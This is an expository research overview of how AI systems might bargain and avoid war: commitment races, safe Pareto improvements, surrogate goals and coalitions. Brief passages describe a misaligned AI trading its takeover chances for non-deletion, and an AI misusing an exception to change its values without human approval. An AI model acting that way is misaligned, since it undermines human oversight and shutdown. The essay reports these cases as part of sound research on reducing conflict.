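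But under the commenter's test, turning down a bad offer is also a threat. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016), the only car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. If the owner refuses $5,300, she gives up a $300 gain in the hope of getting a higher price, so her refusal meets the test. Calling the refusal legitimate and the cable-cutting extortion requires a view about what each party was entitled to beforehand, and the parties may disagree about that as well.

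### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to cooperate with parties that have different standards of fairness without giving them a reason to demand more. He described it for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer.

Suppose A proposes how to split 100 units with B, and B thinks 50 each is fair. If B accepts any offer, A will offer almost nothing. If B rejects everything below 50, both get nothing whenever A's idea of a fair share for B is even slightly lower. Yudkowsky suggests that B accept low offers as often as it can without letting A gain by making them. If A asks for 60 units and offers 40, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so A's expected share is just under 50 units.

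Yudkowsky makes larger demands slightly worse for A by setting the acceptance probability at (50/x)^1.01, where x is the amount A would keep (scaled here to 100 units).

| A keeps | B gets | Chance that B accepts | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 |
| 70 | 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 |

B doesn't have to work out whether A is greedy or sincerely believes that 60 is fair, because B responds the same way in either case. People behave a little like this. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, players accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Proposers who offered $4 therefore earned an average of $4.74, slightly less than the $4.80 earned by those who offered $5. Those who offered $1 earned only $1.80, so people punished very low offers much more harshly than his rule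 requires.

The right probability depends on what happens after a rejection. If war would leave A with d units, A gains nothing by demanding x as long as B accepts with a probability below

(50 − d) / (x − d)

If war is worth 10 units to A, B should accept a demand for 60 slightly less than 80% of the time. If war is worth 40 units to A, as in the first version of the power station example, B should accept less than half the time. The worse war is for A, the less often B has to refuse. Samin applies the rule to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In his version, the fair outcome is worth 2, an aggressor gets 5 if the other driver swerves, and a crash is worth −100. The other driver can swerve about 97% of the time and still make aggression unprofitable.

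The proposal wastes resources whenever two parties sincerely disagree. In the 60–40 case, both get nothing about one time in six, and nearly all of the average loss falls on B, which gets 33 units on average instead of 50. If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 67 to 33 and B believes in the Nash solution, B must reject A's offer slightly more than a quarter of the time. A war between powerful AI systems might happen only once, and a one-in-four chance of it is a large risk to accept for good incentives.

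Some waste may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both always be efficient and give the parties no incentive to lie about their utility functions. In his later proposal, Yudkowsky tried to give up as little efficiency as possible, although he noted that nobody had derived his solution from basic principles.

Before he suggested random rejection, Yudkowsky proposed a rule that did not use chance in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under this rule, a party accepts less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than it would have under that party's idea of a fair deal. Suppose one agent thinks a fair outcome is 12 for each, the other thinks it is 11 for the first and 13 for itself, and each gets 8 without cooperation. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second.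 Both get more than 8, and neither gains by rejecting the other's idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair.

Armstrong replied with a simpler rule that gives each party what the other thinks it deserves. In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits, A would get the 50 units that B considers fair for A, and B would get the 33 that A considers fair for B. This leaves 17 units unused, but it avoids war and gives B more than random rejection would. Its weakness is that A's claim about B's share doesn't affect A's own payoff, so A could cut B's share, or threaten to, at no loss to itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, each step towards a more selfish claim makes the claimant slightly worse off.

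Both versions need binding commitments, because B would rather accept 40 units even after its random draw requires it to reject them. A may also come back with a better offer after a rejection. Suppose B accepts a 90–10 split half the time and, if it rejects, will then accept 50–50. A can open with 90–10 and expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 units. B could refuse to reopen talks after a rejection, but it would then lose good deals when A had a legitimate reason to improve its offer, such as new information about the war. Samin recommends rejecting every early offer and applying the rule only to the last one, though B would still have to recognize which offer was the last.

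B also needs to know how much A values what it is demanding. Samin advises a party that knows nothing about the other's payoffs not to give in at all. If many AI systems followed that advice while they still knew little about each other, they could fight much more often than the 5/6 example suggests.

### Commitment races

B can respond to A's demand only if it hasn't already bound itself to a demand of its own. Suppose A and B can each lock in a demand for either 60 or 40 units. If both demand 60, they fight, and the war is worth 10 units to each. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 units evenly. The table lists A's result first.

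| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A sees that B has already locked in 60, A's best option is to take 40, since the alternative is 10. Whoever commits first and shows it therefore gets 60. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that, for this reason, agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences will want to commit as soon as possible. Such agents will threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

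Now suppose that neither side can see what the other has done. Let q be the probability that A gives to B demanding 60. A then expects

Demanding 60: 10q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 50q

Demanding 40: 40q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 10q

Demanding 60 is better whenever q, the chance that the other side demands 60, is below 1/4. If both sides think q is 20%, each expects 50 units from demanding 60 and 48 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and get 10. Each made the best choice given what it believed, but both were too optimistic.

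Making war worse would help only slightly. Even if war left both sides with nothing, each would still demand 60 whenever it put the chance of a clash below 20%. Accurate beliefs would not remove the danger either. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each demands 60 a quarter of the time, so they go to war one time in sixteen.

A delay in verification can have the same effect as secrecy. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other did. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) studies a related problem in which one party claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly. Conflict sometimes happens even though both know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In a repeated version,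 the threat of future conflict can deter aggressive claims if both parties see the same signal of the claim, but deterrence may be impossible if only the party responding to the claim sees it.

Kokotajlo points out that an agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because what matters is how much it has learned about the other side's commitments before making its own. If A works out by simulation that B will commit to 60, A is in the weaker position even if B hasn't committed yet. Thinking about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, so agents have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully.

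Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could end in disaster. Two AI systems each commit early on, as a defense, to resist and severely punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are committed to all-out war. In the example with 100 units, A would treat B's demand for 50 as bullying, and B would treat A's demand for 67 the same way.

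One objection is that advanced AI systems would foresee the danger of incompatible commitments and choose better ones. Kokotajlo replies that the systems may commit while they are still relatively unwise, because waiting would let others commit first. Another objection is that people seldom carry out extreme threats. He answers that an AI could bind itself to a threat by changing its code, and could prove its commitment to others more easily than a person could. It might also face opponents too weak to retaliate, and would have less reason to protect its reputation if it didn't expect to meet other powerful agents later.

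Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. The strength of the incentive to commit early depends on how soon AI systems can make commitments that others can verify, because a system gains nothing by rushing to make a commitment it can't show to anyone.

### DiGiovanni's two-phase model

Program games usually assume that everyone chooses a program at the same time. DiGiovanni drops this assumption in his 2026 model to represent a race. Two agents, Alice and Bob, interact before and after a time T, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

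After T, the programs exchange their demands. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob split the resource accordingly. If Alice's program has locked in 50% and Bob's has locked in 70%, each side does whatever its program specifies for a failed negotiation, which could be war.

Most of the strategy takes place before T, when each agent can commit to something, open or close a channel of information about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Each has to choose without knowing exactly what the other is doing.

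A commitment made before T can be partial. Alice might bind herself never to accept less than 50% and leave everything else open. She might also hand later decisions to a successor with a certain decision theory, or publish a rule that her system must treat both parties impartially. These steps give her some of the benefit of committing early without fixing a complete program before she understands the situation. But partial commitments can still conflict. If Alice will never accept less than 50% and Bob will never accept less than 55%, nothing they learn later can lead to a deal unless their commitments allow exceptions.

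Alice might close an information channel to protect herself while she is unable to commit. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. Bob could lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will see it and give in. If she can't see his demand, it can't influence her. In the table above, Bob gets 60 if Alice sees his commitment and yields, but if she can't see it, she might also demand 60. If he thinks this is more than 25% likely, he does better to demand 40. DiGiovanni warns that closing the channel is risky, because Bob might close his own for the same reason.

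Programs can also respond to each other, which a simple demand for 60 or 40 can't do. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least 50% and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program always yields, Alice gets 100%. If Bob runs the same program as Alice, whether they reach a deal depends on what each copy can prove about the other and on how the rest of the program is written. Conditional commitments can therefore give each side a reason to look as if it will never yield.

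DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because before T, Alice can respond only to the program she expects Bob to choose, and her expectation may be wrong. In the simple game of demands, 60–40 and 40–60 are equilibria. It is not an equilibrium for both parties to demand 60, but two optimistic parties end up doing so. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up by the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the word as a source of confusion in research on AI bargaining.

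The model leaves out private information, partly credible commitments, reputation, third parties, and the choices of human developers, who might train systems to be cooperative. It is mainly useful for identifying decisions before T that could make a later clash hard to avoid. DiGiovanni doesn't use it to estimate how likely war is. He favours safe Pareto improvements as a remedy partly because they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

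### Would a better policy end the race?

Samin argues that commitment races should not happen between sufficiently capable agents, because B can ignore when A made its commitment. If A commits to demanding 60 units and war is worth 10 units to A, B accepts slightly less than 80% of the time, however early A committed. A then expects just under 50 units, so it gains nothing by committing early. An agent that follows updateless decision theory could keep to this policy without any special commitment, because it sticks to the plan it chose at the start.

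A commenter on Samin's post objected that A can refuse to let B's policy influence its demand, just as B can refuse to let A's demand influence its policy. Suppose A always asks for 60 and B accepts 80% of the time. A gets almost 50 units on average, nearly as much as it would from a fair deal. B gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34, less than the 40 it would get by always accepting. Each side wants the other to adapt, so the race to lock in demands becomes a race to lock in policies. The commenter thought that some factors, such as cooperation among the targets of threats, could favour the targets, but that others could favour those who make threats.

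Updateless agents may also start with beliefs that lead them into conflict. Suppose A initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will hold out for 60. A's best plan may be to demand 60 and stick to it even after learning that B has done the same, because being willing to back down would have weakened its demand in the more likely case that B wouldn't hold out. If B started with similar beliefs about A, neither will back down. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so agents could rush into that too. DiGiovanni likewise counts deciding to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, and his model leaves open whether the theory makes other commitments unnecessary.

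An agent must also decide whether to yield to opponents that don't seem to reason. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, since refusing to swerve won't deter boulders. But if agents yield to whatever they can't deter, others gain by making themselves seem impossible to deter, or by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Samin proposes yielding only if nobody created the obstacle to influence the decision. This rule works if B can find out where the obstacle came from. It is harder to apply if A built a simple successor long ago and then shut itself down, because B has to guess why the successor demands 60.

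*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed another solution, in which a superintelligence would avoid its opponent's influence by refusing to simulate that opponent until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim was that if both sides raced to commit and their demands overlapped a little, the solution might still stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

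In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. The objections to Samin's policy support his caution. The policy makes clashes less frequent when both sides use it and have similar ideas of fairness, but it can't make an opponent adopt it.

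A and B could also agree on a waiting period during which neither side's commitments were binding. If both announced a demand for 60, they would see the conflict in time to withdraw. However, each might wait until the last moment in the hope that the other would withdraw first. They would also have to agree on the waiting period before either had made a binding commitment, so systems that had locked in their demands before they met could not use one.

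## Reducing the damage when bargaining fails

A and B may be unable to rule out incompatible demands, but they can agree beforehand on what happens if their demands clash. Making war less destructive can, on its own, leave both of them worse off. In the earlier game, each side demands 60 or 40 units without seeing the other's choice, and war is worth 10 units to each. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each demands 60 a quarter of the time and expects 47.5 units. If they agree to limit the fighting so that war is worth 30 units to each, demanding 60 becomes less risky, and in the new equilibrium each does it half the time. They then clash one time in four instead of one time in sixteen, and each expects only 45 units.

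The systems would do better if each could commit to bargaining as though war were still worth 10 units. Each would then demand 60 units as rarely as before but get 30 from a clash, and would expect 48.75 units overall.

### What "safe" means

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for players who each send a representative to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't say how they will play, or even how likely each outcome is. By default, each player tells its representative to play the original game as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the players could jointly change these instructions, for example by ruling out some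 strategies or assigning different values to the outcomes, in a way that was certain to be better for everyone.

DiGiovanni gives a more general definition in his research agenda of April 2026. Let p be the list of strategies the parties would originally use, P the set of all such lists under consideration, and f a change that turns p into a new list f(p). Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P

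At least one party must also gain in at least one case, which excludes changes that do nothing. In the game above, p is a pair of demands. If both demands are 60, f replaces a war worth 10 units to each party with one worth 30. For any other pair, f changes nothing.

The improvement is safe because the comparison holds in each case, so A doesn't have to predict how B would have bargained. Both can gain even if they disagree over whether to use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If each side also keeps its original demands, neither loses bargaining power.

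A and B still fight in this example, so "safe" does not mean peaceful. It also does not mean that each party will want to take part. The guarantee compares f(p) with p for the same p, so it does not cover cases where the parties raise their demands because they expect f to protect them.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal added to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann with coining the term in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the added goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from the real target.

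In the earlier example of extortion, A and B had 50 units each, and A threatened to cut B's cables unless B handed over 12.5. Carrying out the threat would leave A with 45 units and B with 20. Suppose B now builds a successor that would slightly rather lose its cables than have a certain red lamp lit. A would lose 5 units by cutting the cables but only 4, in electricity, by lighting the lamp. A now does better by threatening to light the lamp, because B's successor is at least as likely to give in and A loses less if it refuses.

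Suppose B's side gives in 80% of the time under either threat:

| What A threatens | A expects | B expects, by its original goal |
|---|---|---|
| To cut the cables | 59 | 34 |
| To light the lamp | 59.2 | 40 |

The surrogate goal helps B because a threat that A carries out no longer destroys anything B originally cared about. B still hands over 12.5 units as often as before, so the goal doesn't protect it from extortion. A also gains a little, so it has no reason to object.

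DiGiovanni notes that B doesn't have to change its preferences this broadly. It could instead adopt a policy of conceding to threats against the lamp exactly as often as it would to threats against the cables that are equally credible but take A slightly more units to carry out. If A isn't sure B will follow this policy, B can compensate A for the risk by choosing a lamp that takes fewer units to light.

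But B's position is weaker when A loses less by lighting the lamp. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this using the Nash bargaining solution, which gives A 62.5 units if A threatens to cut the cables. A gets 63 if it instead threatens to light the lamp at a loss of 4 units, and would get 65 if it lost nothing by lighting it. B would therefore like A to lose almost as much by lighting the lamp as by cutting the cables.

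To choose such a lamp, B needs to know how much A would lose by cutting the cables. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information about the relative appeal of the two threats as a key obstacle. If A would really lose only 3 units by cutting the cables, the 4-unit lamp won't attract the threat. B could choose a lamp of far fewer units to be sure of attracting it, but would then concede more than necessary whenever a lamp of more units would have worked.

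### Simulated war

The parties can also bargain just as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war. In the example where A would win with probability 0.6, a real war is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B. A faithful simulation has the same odds but destroys nothing, so it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though he says there are important differences.

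If both sides agree on the odds, a lottery would work as well as a simulated war, but a simulation can work even when they disagree. In the earlier example, where A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, no lottery satisfies both, for the same reason that no division did. But each prefers a simulated war to a real one, because it expects the same chance of victory without the losses.

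Both sides have to agree that the simulation is accurate. Each would have to supply the details of its forces, including any hidden weakness, so it would need some assurance that the other side couldn't extract them. The loser also has to be unable to start the real war afterwards. Simulated war therefore works only for systems that have already solved much of the verification and commitment problem.

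### Renegotiation programs

A *renegotiation program* first makes its usual demand. If this would lead to conflict with another renegotiation program, it proposes something better for both sides than that conflict, such as a simulated war. If the two proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise, each does what it would have done anyway.

In DiGiovanni's example, A and B negotiate over a successor's values and submit their programs at the same time to a central server. A's original program demands 50% of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's program sets off the device.

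Now suppose both sides submit renegotiation programs. A's program still demands 50% and B's still demands 80%, so they fail to agree. Both programs then propose that each side attempt to take over without a doomsday device. Because the proposals match, the two sides fight a contest that either might win and both might survive. If only one side had submitted a renegotiation program, B's program would have triggered the device as before.

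### Why a party might refuse

B might become more aggressive once it knows that a clash won't be fatal. Fear of its own doomsday device might have kept B's demand down to 50%, which A would have accepted. If B demands 80% only because it expects the programs to remove the device, A gets a war instead of an even split. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage B to demand more.

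DiGiovanni offers two provisional definitions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, a party makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known, before choosing, that the other side would not take part.

Suppose A expects B to use a renegotiation program, so it decides to risk demanding 60%. A's program demands 60% whether or not B's program renegotiates, which satisfies participation independence. But A would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B wouldn't take part, so A violates foreknowledge independence. If B turns out to have an ordinary program that demands 45%, A's demand of 60% leads to a real war that a demand of 50% would have avoided.

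The argument for participation independence is simply that B can't weaken its position by joining if A's demand doesn't depend on whether B takes part. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. As the example shows, foreknowledge independence prevents a method for limiting war from causing wars with parties that don't use it.

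The parties might also prefer different improvements. If A proposes a contest without the doomsday device and B proposes a lottery that favours B, the proposals don't match and B's program triggers the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. It could revive the original dispute as one over which improvement to adopt.

### A guarantee against the worst outcomes

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. Its players assign probabilities to what others will do, and each submits the program it expects to serve it best, but those expectations can be wrong. In one example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for the people they represent, who meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

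| Choice | Value to the first person | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each person thinks the other's program will probably yield to a firm demand, the first submits "always slot 1" and the second submits "always slot 2". Both get nothing, even though their programs could have read each other.

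The guarantee concerns each party's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off:

mᵢ = min of uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a

In the scheduling game, the least each person gets when the other gets their way is 1, so mᵢ is 1 for both. According to the theorem, under certain assumptions, parties will always be willing to use programs that together give each of them at least mᵢ, so no party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

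The programs achieve this by proposing sets of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both sides. After the clash over slots, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first person's program adds every outcome that is worth at least 1 to the first person and exactly 1 to the second.
2. If the second program accepts none of these, the addition changes nothing. If it accepts one, the first person does at least as well as before.
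3. The second person's program has the same reason to add every outcome worth at least 1 to the second person and exactly 1 to the first.
4. Both sets now contain the outcome worth 1 to each, so the programs reach that or something better for both.

Each program chooses its set after reading how the other chooses. Otherwise, adding slot 3 could leave a person worse off. Suppose the two programs would have agreed on a two-in-three chance of slot 1, which is worth 2 to the first person. If the first program accepted slot 3 no matter which program it faced, the rule might pick slot 3 instead, and the first person would get only 1.

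The programs avoid more generous fallbacks because the other side could exploit such offers. If the first program also accepted an outcome worth 1.5 to the first person and 2.5 to the second, the second program would have a reason to reject any outcome worth less than 2.5 to the second person. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that nothing above mᵢ can be guaranteed in general, since each party may be confident enough of getting its favourite outcome to hold out for it.

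The guarantee has value only when conflict is worse than surrender, so it protects against mutual ruin more than against ordinary war. In the power station example, each side's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the 100 units. Both expect more than that from war, so the theorem guarantees them nothing they wouldn't get by fighting. But suppose each system also has 30 units elsewhere that a doomsday device would destroy. A system that surrendered would still have those 30 units, while the device would leave it with none, so the theorem would rule out the device.

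### What the theorem assumes

One assumption is that the parties choose their programs simultaneously, so neither can influence the other by committing first. A commitment race would violate this assumption. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on it, but he has not checked this fully.

Each party must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallbacks described above. The justification for assuming this is that A can offer B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder in response, so B would lose the fallback by doing so. But B might fear that reacting to the details of A's program would leave it open to exploitation. It could then look only at whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against every party that does.

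Verification is also demanding, because each program must read the other and establish how it would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B would have demanded less if A had refused to renegotiate. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because A would only need to check that B had changed its goal and handed over its decisions. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs and that, when two programs are equally good for them, they choose the one that accepts more fallbacks.

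DiGiovanni, the lead author, has since acknowledged a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out in one of the algorithms. The algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressively that program renegotiates. In the scheduling game, the second person is guaranteed 1, so they risk little by refusing everything except slot 2. This undermines the belief that nobody will punish the offer. Making the offer conditional on the other side's restraint appears to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni says this fix still needs formal confirmation. Until then, the theorem is stronger evidence that such a guarantee may be possible than that these programs provide it.

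### Is the default the right comparison?

An improvement on the default isn't necessarily better than every other option, a problem Oesterheld raised in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In his framework with Conitzer, the new instructions to the representatives are better for everyone than telling them to play the original game. But B could also tell its representative never to give in to threats. B can know that a surrogate goal is better than the default without knowing whether it is better than refusing to give in.

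DiGiovanni describes two possible ways to close the gap. One is to find a change that improves on every strategy the parties might use, so that no strategy has to be treated as the default. The 2024 theorem is an attempt at this, since a party can add renegotiation to any program, including one that never gives in. The other is for B to adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide how firmly to resist threats. By then B cares about the lamp and has the same reasons for caution as before.

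Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher who wrote up objections to surrogate goals, considers the usual framing unrealistic because it begins after the parties have chosen their representatives. Real parties often know before choosing that a clash will be harmless, and might choose differently, much as a client with little to lose might hire a more aggressive lawyer. One reply is that people often stick with their usual lawyer and can't easily tell how aggressive each lawyer is. That may be less true of AI systems, because developers can train them to be more or less aggressive and test the result. Oesterheld similarly worries that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might train it differently in the meantime because of that plan.

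### Improvements that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals require one side to see how the other's representative makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for improvements that need only promises an observer can check afterwards, which courts or concern for reputation could enforce. One method is a *token game*, in which each party writes down a move, both reveal their moves at the same time, and they then carry out the real actions they have agreed to assign to that pair of moves.

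In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free sea passage. Each can claim it by announcing its claim diplomatically or by sending its navy. The table gives the payoffs before and after the countries agree to a token game.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

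Every original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.) The extra value arises because one country can control the whole passage, including the part in the other's territory, and this is worth more in total than control of the disputed part alone. Neither country would normally claim that much, because international outrage would favour the other side. If only the first country writes "navy", they draw lots for the whole passage, and the first has a two-thirds chance of winning. If both write "navy", war and joint control are equally likely, which gives a payoff of −4.

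Making war less destructive backfired in the game at the start of this section because it changed the value of only one outcome. Here, the same formula applies to every outcome, so the countries face the same trade-offs as before and have no new reason to send their navies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will therefore make the same choices, and that they never choose an action that is worse than another no matter what the other side does. The first assumption is plausible, but a country that thinks of the token game as practice might take more risks.

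*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments and outside investors. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers instead play a token version, with no real crash, and promise to pay an investor 24 if the token result is a crash. That would leave them with −18 in total, as a real crash would, so each has the same reason to swerve. But the 24 units that a real crash would have destroyed go to the investor. If the investor expects a token crash one time in 36, the promise is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The drivers sell it for that price and share the money.

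The investor must have no influence on how the drivers play, and the drivers mustn't learn the price until afterwards, because the price could reveal how likely others think a crash is. Two separate pairs of players could also exchange such promises without an investor. AI systems fighting over most of the world's resources might have difficulty finding an outsider able to collect the payment.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Allowing payments in token games made improvements substantially more common and larger than with earlier methods. But payments also let the players redistribute the gains, which tended to make it harder for them to agree on which improvement to use. Random payoffs don't resemble those of real disputes, so the results compare the methods but don't show how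 often any of them would prevent a war.

### How early decisions could rule these methods out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident, because developers or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against it drifting from its intended goals. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

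He thinks this exception would add little risk. That depends on whether the AI can be trusted to apply it, since an AI trying to change its values for other reasons could call the change a surrogate goal or claim that nobody was available to ask.

An AI system could also make a commitment that rules out less destructive alternatives to fighting. If it binds itself to fight any party that demands more than half, without exception, it can't later replace the fight with a simulation, even if both sides would prefer one. A commitment that allowed for a less destructive fallback would preserve the same demand without ruling out the simulation.

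The order of commitments may matter too. If B settles its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal, knowing that threats will later target the lamp, it can make reckless demands without endangering its original goal. Other parties may then refuse to target the lamp. Surrogate goals might therefore work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. This is more likely to be true if other parties insist on foreknowledge independence.

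DiGiovanni proposes giving developers and AI systems a checklist of such mistakes and testing whether current models recognize them. He also suggests adding good explanations of safe Pareto improvements to training data. These measures would postpone the choice of method, so they would not help if a conflict broke out before anyone had put one in place.

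## Coalitions, weak parties and humans

### What peace gives a weak party

A peaceful settlement can avoid all the losses of war and still leave one side with almost nothing. Suppose A would win a war over 100 units with probability 0.99, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. War is worth 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 units to A and 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 0 to B. Any settlement that both prefer to war therefore gives B between 0 and 2 units.

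B's upper limit is the 1 unit that its chance of winning is worth plus the 1 unit that A would lose by fighting. Even if B can't improve its odds of winning, it can raise this limit by increasing A's losses from war. If A would lose 10 units instead of 1, the limit rises from 2 units to 11. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that humans might do this with a "dead hand" system, which would automatically destroy resources that AI systems value if those systems seized power.

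An AI system can also be the weak party. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, describes one that puts its chance of taking over the world at 20%. The AI offers not to try if its developers give it a fifth of what is at stake and don't delete it. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chance to 5%, its share falls too. *Agenda* also considers an AI with a 99.9% chance of success, where a split in proportion to the odds would leave humans with a thousandth of what is at stake.

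A weak party's share may also be too small to use. Suppose B needs 5 units to survive and has no use for fewer. It would rather fight for its one-in-a-hundred chance of winning than accept a guaranteed 2 units. A lottery could still prevent the war. If B gets 5 units with a probability just under 40%, A gives up slightly less than 2 units on average, and B is far more likely to survive than it would be in a war.

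### Three systems, any two of which can win

With a third system, C, there may be no stable settlement. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and any two can take everything from the third without loss. Under any division, some pair can do better by taking the third's share.

| Units for A | Units for B | Units for C | A pair that can do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | 33 | A and B, with 50 each |
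| 50 | 50 | 0 | A and C, with 60 and 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | B and C, with 50 each |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | A and B, with 40 and 60 |

Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the *core*. A division is in the core if no group could break away and get more for every one of its members. Here the core is empty. A stable division would have to give each of the three pairs at least the 100 units it could seize, which adds up to at least 300. That sum counts each system twice, so the three systems would need at least 150 units, and there are only 100.

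The destruction war causes does less to prevent it among three or more systems than between two, where any loss from war creates a bargaining range. An even split among three gives each pair about 67 units, so a pair can gain by attacking the third unless the attack destroys at least a third of the station. With 101 equal systems, any 51 of which can overpower the rest, the attack would have to destroy almost half.

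Binding agreements can stop the cycle, but the result depends on who signs first. If A and B irrevocably commit to an even split between themselves, the outcome is stable and C gets nothing, because C can't win either over with a better offer. An even split among all three is also stable if they commit to it before any pair forms. They have good reason to do so while nobody knows who would be left out. If an attack destroyed a tenth of the station, each system would have a two-thirds chance of getting 45 units, or 30 on average, while the three-way split guarantees 33. But a system that already has a partner would refuse the three-way split, so each has a reason to find a partner quickly.

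Merging works the same way. If all three merge, no separate members remain to change sides. If only A and B merge, C becomes a weak party facing a much stronger one.

C may be safer when the others can't trust each other. Suppose A could defeat B alone nine times out of ten, with each side losing 5 units, but B and C together could hold A off. If B helped A destroy C, it would then face A alone and could expect a settlement of only 5 to 15 units. B does better by keeping its 33 and defending C. If A could credibly promise B half of everything, B would join the attack. The methods that let two AI systems keep peace with each other can therefore make a third party less safe.

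### Would law among AI systems protect humans?

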